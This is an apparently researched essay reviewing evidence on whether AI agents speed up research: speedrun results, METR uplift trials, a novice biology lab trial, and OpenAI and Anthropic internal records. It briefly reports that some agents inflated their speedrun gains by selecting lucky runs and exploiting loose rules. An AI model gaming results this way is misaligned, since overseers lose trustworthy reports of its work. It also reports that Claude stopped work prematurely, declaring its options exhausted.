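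Two analyses suggest that the agents' contribution to the speedrun was modest for its cost. In April, METR (2026) found that four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person, but judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. In July, METR (2026) compared what agents and people achieve for the same money. It estimated very roughly that making training 1% faster costs $2,500 in human labour. Agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from nothing to $3,000 depending on the model. At $3,000, both would make training about 1.2% faster.

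METR also reran the agents' solutions to check their reported gains. The improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, because those agents had only been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than they first appeared. METR's scaffold was probably inefficient, with experiments accounting for most of the cost, but METR doubts that a better scaffold would have changed the result much.

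### Evidence, dead ends and knowing when to stop

A fixed metric spares an agent most of the decisions that went wrong in the shadow evaluations, such as deciding what counts as evidence. The agent studying personality had to set its own standard of evidence and set it too low. In Prime Intellect's August test, by contrast, an agent claiming a record had to train its model eight times with random seeds it couldn't change, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Earlier agents had abused looser rules, but hundreds of automatic audits found no cheating under the new ones.

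Wrongly abandoning an idea also does less harm in the speedrun, because an agent can test the idea again and see immediately whether it helps. The best models often retested ideas. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned and found a new record. Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its previous record, after another change made them useless. Weaker models gave up on whole families of ideas after one run, and Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

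Some models therefore already handle dead ends well when they get quick and reliable feedback. In the May runs, even the leading agents had dropped promising ideas too early and rarely checked whether old components still helped. It is less certain that models will show the same skill in open research, because a bad choice of data doesn't produce a number that reveals the mistake.

Knowing when a result is good enough is difficult in both settings, but a metric makes errors visible. In May, Claude stopped its first series of speedrun experiments, declared its options "exhausted", and waited for more than two hours until somebody told it to continue. Its best result then was 3,100 steps. Later runs, helped by new ideas from human contestants, brought this down to 2,930, so there had been room for improvement. When the TabPFN agent declared its project finished, there was no metric for how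 much better the paper might have been, and it took an expert to see that it wasn't good enough.

Some open questions can become metric problems if a person does this part of the work first. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents public benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, and asked them to find training methods that reduce it. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, largely preserved the models' general ability, and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents did not have to decide how to measure deception, the kind of decision the agent studying personality got wrong.

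AI as Normal Technology uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole, to explain why this matters for the pace of research. If agents do a share *s* of the work 100 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/100)

Research speeds up by a factor of about 2 when half of the work has a metric that agents can improve, and by about 9 when 90% of it does. A team that has to do half of the work itself would gain little from even faster agents, because infinitely fast ones would only double the speed of its research.

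## Measured effects on working researchers

A benchmark is a guide to usefulness only if it predicts uplift, the change in what people achieve when they work with a model. Testing this requires at least two models with different scores and a measure of how much each one helps. Most uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can show whether AI helps, but not whether the higher-scoring model helps more.

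### How to measure uplift

Comparing researchers who choose to use AI with those who don't is a poor test, because ambitious or well-funded people may take up new tools first. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who may use AI, or on which tasks. A large difference in results then probably comes from the AI.

Experimenters studying AI's effect on researchers can give all participants the same task or let them carry on with their own work. A shared task makes results easy to compare, but it may be unlike anything the participants normally do. Their own work is more relevant, but some jobs take twenty times as long as others, so experimenters need hundreds of jobs to detect a modest effect. Experimenters can measure how long each job takes, or how good the result is after a set time. Measuring only time can be misleading if people do better or worse work with AI than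 without it.

AI also changes which jobs people take on. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week thinking and writing and ten hours making charts. AI lets her make charts ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. She could now do her old week's work in 31 hours, an uplift of 40/31, or 1.29. If she keeps spending ten hours on charts, though, she makes ten times as many. That new week's work would have taken her 130 hours by hand, an uplift of 3.25. The extra charts are worth something to her, but less than the first ones were, so the value of her work has risen by an amount between the two. METR (2026) states the general rule, which comes from the economics of price indices:

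uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Researchers can easily ask people how much AI helps them, but people can't observe how long the same job would have taken without it. In its survey of AI users, METR (2026) tried to improve the answers by asking separately about speed and value, which it defined by what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. This keeps people from assuming that a hundred charts made quickly are all useful, but they still have to guess how they would have done without AI.

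### METR's trials with programmers

In METR's best-known trial, programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so a survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

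Benchmarks would also have predicted a speedup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of about an hour, so it could do many of programmers' individual tasks. The trial used tools from only one period, so it can't show whether a better model would have slowed people less.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 programmers, typically with ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

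| Programmers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten from the original trial, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero, but the estimates in the first two rows differ from each other. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the programmers who returned. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.69, and probably lies between 0.50 and 0.95 if the intervals are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent. AI therefore seems to have become more helpful to these programmers over a period in which models' benchmark scores rose steeply. Better models may not be the whole reason,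 since the programmers also had months to learn how to use AI.

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because the people who expected AI to help them most avoided the trial. Some refused to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

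Leaving a few such jobs out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 with AI, a saving of 66%. If she submits only the first eight, the trial finds a saving of 5%. But if she would take on the other two only because AI makes them feasible, 66% overstates its value, because she would never have spent 40 hours doing them by hand.

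METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One never finished any of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. It also thinks AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

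### Two models on one fixed task

If programmers won't work without AI, an experimenter can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Each participant was randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

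This pilot is the most direct evidence so far that a model with higher benchmark scores also helps researchers more. Fable 5, the newer model, had far outscored even Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.6, on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. But the pilot compares only one pair of models, and the higher scorer would come out ahead half the time even if benchmark scores had nothing to do with uplift. The two models are also far enough apart that almost any benchmark would rank them correctly. Comparing Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which are roughly level on the ECI, would be more useful to someone choosing a model today.

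A speedup of 1.8 times may correspond to a much smaller improvement in the result. Most people make their largest gains on a slow script early and then struggle for the rest. Suppose the improvement after *t* hours is proportional to *t*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *b* is below 1 because progress slows. After eight hours, people with Fable 5 would then be ahead by a factor of

(8 / 4.4)<sup>*b*</sup>

Their improvement is 35% larger if *b* is a half and 16% larger if it is a quarter. A team with a fixed target would care about the hours saved, while a team with a fixed deadline would care about the better result.

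The task also suits AI because a program can time the script, as in the speedrun, and nobody has to decide what is worth optimising. The ratio could be smaller on a project where the hard part is choosing the experiment. The pilot does not measure uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them as much as AI slowed the programmers in early 2025, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast. METR published the work as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports.

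### Novices in a biology laboratory

One large trial has tested whether AI helps with hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

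The five tasks included accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting in virology and DNA assembly. Leading models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of this kind. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the other group.

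So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In an analysis planned after the fact, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with a modest benefit or none, but not with the success people might have expected from the models' test scores.

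The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But if AI had no effect, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that at least one of four independent comparisons would favour it this strongly. The AI group did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

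Judging by the participants' records, AI's help was limited in the DNA task, where models often proposed wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle a flask or what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

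Experts wrote the benchmark questions and used technical terms, whereas novices, Hong and colleagues suspect, couldn't tell when an answer was wrong or what to ask next. If so, a trained biologist would get more out of the same model. That is plausible, but expertise alone didn't help the programmers in METR's first trial, who lost time despite knowing their projects very well. Prompting skill may also matter. Two in five novices in the AI group never uploaded an image, although heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells.

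Participants could use any of the models and switch between them, so the trial can't show whether the model with the highest biology score helped most. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Developers could welcome either result, since a small effect makes their models look safe and a large one makes them look useful. The researchers limited any influence from funders by preregistering their main analysis and keeping the analysts unaware of who had used AI. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes with sequences.

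### What OpenAI's task records measure

AI companies can collect data on their own researchers without asking anyone to give up AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* because benchmarks may not reflect how much real research work AI has taken over. Their proposed measures include how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than people, and how often AI mistakes get past human reviewers.

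OpenAI has published two reports of this kind. The November one, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", covers agents' use, researchers' time and the resulting code and experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help:

| Tasks | Period | Completed unaided |
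|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

These records are more relevant than most task suites because they cover real jobs that a researcher wanted done, but they give only a success rate and don't measure uplift. By the earlier formula for checking time, handing over a three-hour job with a 46% chance of success saves time only if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. Jobs that an agent finishes with some human help also save time, but the unaided success rate excludes them. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), more than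 half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

The success rates have risen as the models behind the agents got better at benchmarks, as would be expected if scores predict usefulness. But researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. If an agent always succeeds on 70% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy jobs from 10% to 50% raises its overall success rate from 25% to 45% with no improvement in the model. The rising rates could also understate how much the agents have improved, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more complex tasks.

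A language model classifies tasks by whether they succeeded, using whatever evidence it can find. The September figures left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 of 100 tasks are uncertain and the agent succeeds on 32 of the other 70, the published rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. An experiment whose conclusion nobody has checked is presumably harder to classify than a program that runs, so the published rates may be less informative about the parts of research that need the most judgment.

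A manager at OpenAI could not have predicted success rates of 79% on one kind of job and 25% on another from a single benchmark score, or from a time horizon, since METR's curve gives the same success rate for all tasks of the same length. The difference between the two jobs is larger than the gain on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. Someone deciding what to delegate could therefore learn more from a few weeks of records of success on each kind of job than from the next model's benchmark score.

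OpenAI sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in good results, and outsiders can't check its logs. Its researchers also use far more AI than most scientists can afford. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If a university paid for the median amount for a researcher who costs it $500 a day, her output would need to rise nearly sixfold for the university to get the same output per dollar.

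Given a hypothetical choice, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If output is otherwise proportional to headcount, the smaller team would produce at least as much as the full team without agents if the agents raised each remaining person's output by at least two thirds (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67).

### From code to progress at Anthropic

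Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa uses a standard economic model to estimate the difference. If output depends on code *q*<sub>c</sub> and other work *q*<sub>o</sub>, with a share *β* of working time originally going to code, then

research output = *q*<sub>c</sub><sup>*β*</sup> × *q*<sub>o</sub><sup>1−*β*</sup>

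If code rises by a factor of *M* and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of *M*<sup>*β*</sup>. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 2.83. For the earlier charts example, the formula gives 10<sup>0.25</sup>, or 1.78, which lies between the two uplifts calculated there.

The uplift estimate depends on how much the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times and the uplift about 2.1. The uplift would be lower still if people are writing programs of little value because doing so has become easy and fun. Kwa settles on an estimate of about 2.5 and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

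Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 survey, with a median self-reported gain in output of four times. In that quarter, each contributor's code output was 5.8 times the old level, which gives an uplift of 2.4 by Kwa's formula. The staff may also have been counting help with work other than code. METR (2026) had separately reviewed a survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because of its sample size and framing and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

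Researchers' code output rose as Anthropic's models improved, from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times. This is some evidence that better-scoring models helped more, but it measures only the amount of code, and researchers may also have become more willing to let AI write it.

METR then tried to measure progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work inside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR studied internal results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives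 the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Kwa's figures imply a similar increase. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power for the rest, so an uplift of 2.83 per researcher multiplies the pace of progress by 2.83<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.77. The agreement may be a coincidence, because both estimates are very uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

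This evidence is partly circular as a test of whether benchmarks predict usefulness, because the public part of METR's case relies mainly on how fast Anthropic's models have climbed on benchmark indices such as the ECI. If METR is right, AI has been very useful for one kind of research, making models that score higher on tests with clear answers. That is weak evidence that Anthropic's researchers now reach better conclusions about questions that no test covers. METR's account does fit the idea that stronger models help more, since METR thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025, when the models were weaker.

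Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't judge the strength of that material themselves. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its models speed up research. However, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their conclusions.

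### What scientists report

For scientists who don't build AI, the evidence comes from surveys and usage logs. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked AI what to investigate, but those developing a specific question usually supplied their own idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. Reasoning tests start from a finished question, so they measure neither kind of help. Scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

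These logs record what people do with AI but don't measure how much it helps. A scientist who doesn't ask ChatGPT for a correction may have accepted a good answer, fixed a bad one herself or missed a mistake. In a survey that accompanied the logs, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who sign up for a ChatGPT plan are likely to think well of it. All three authors have ties to OpenAI.
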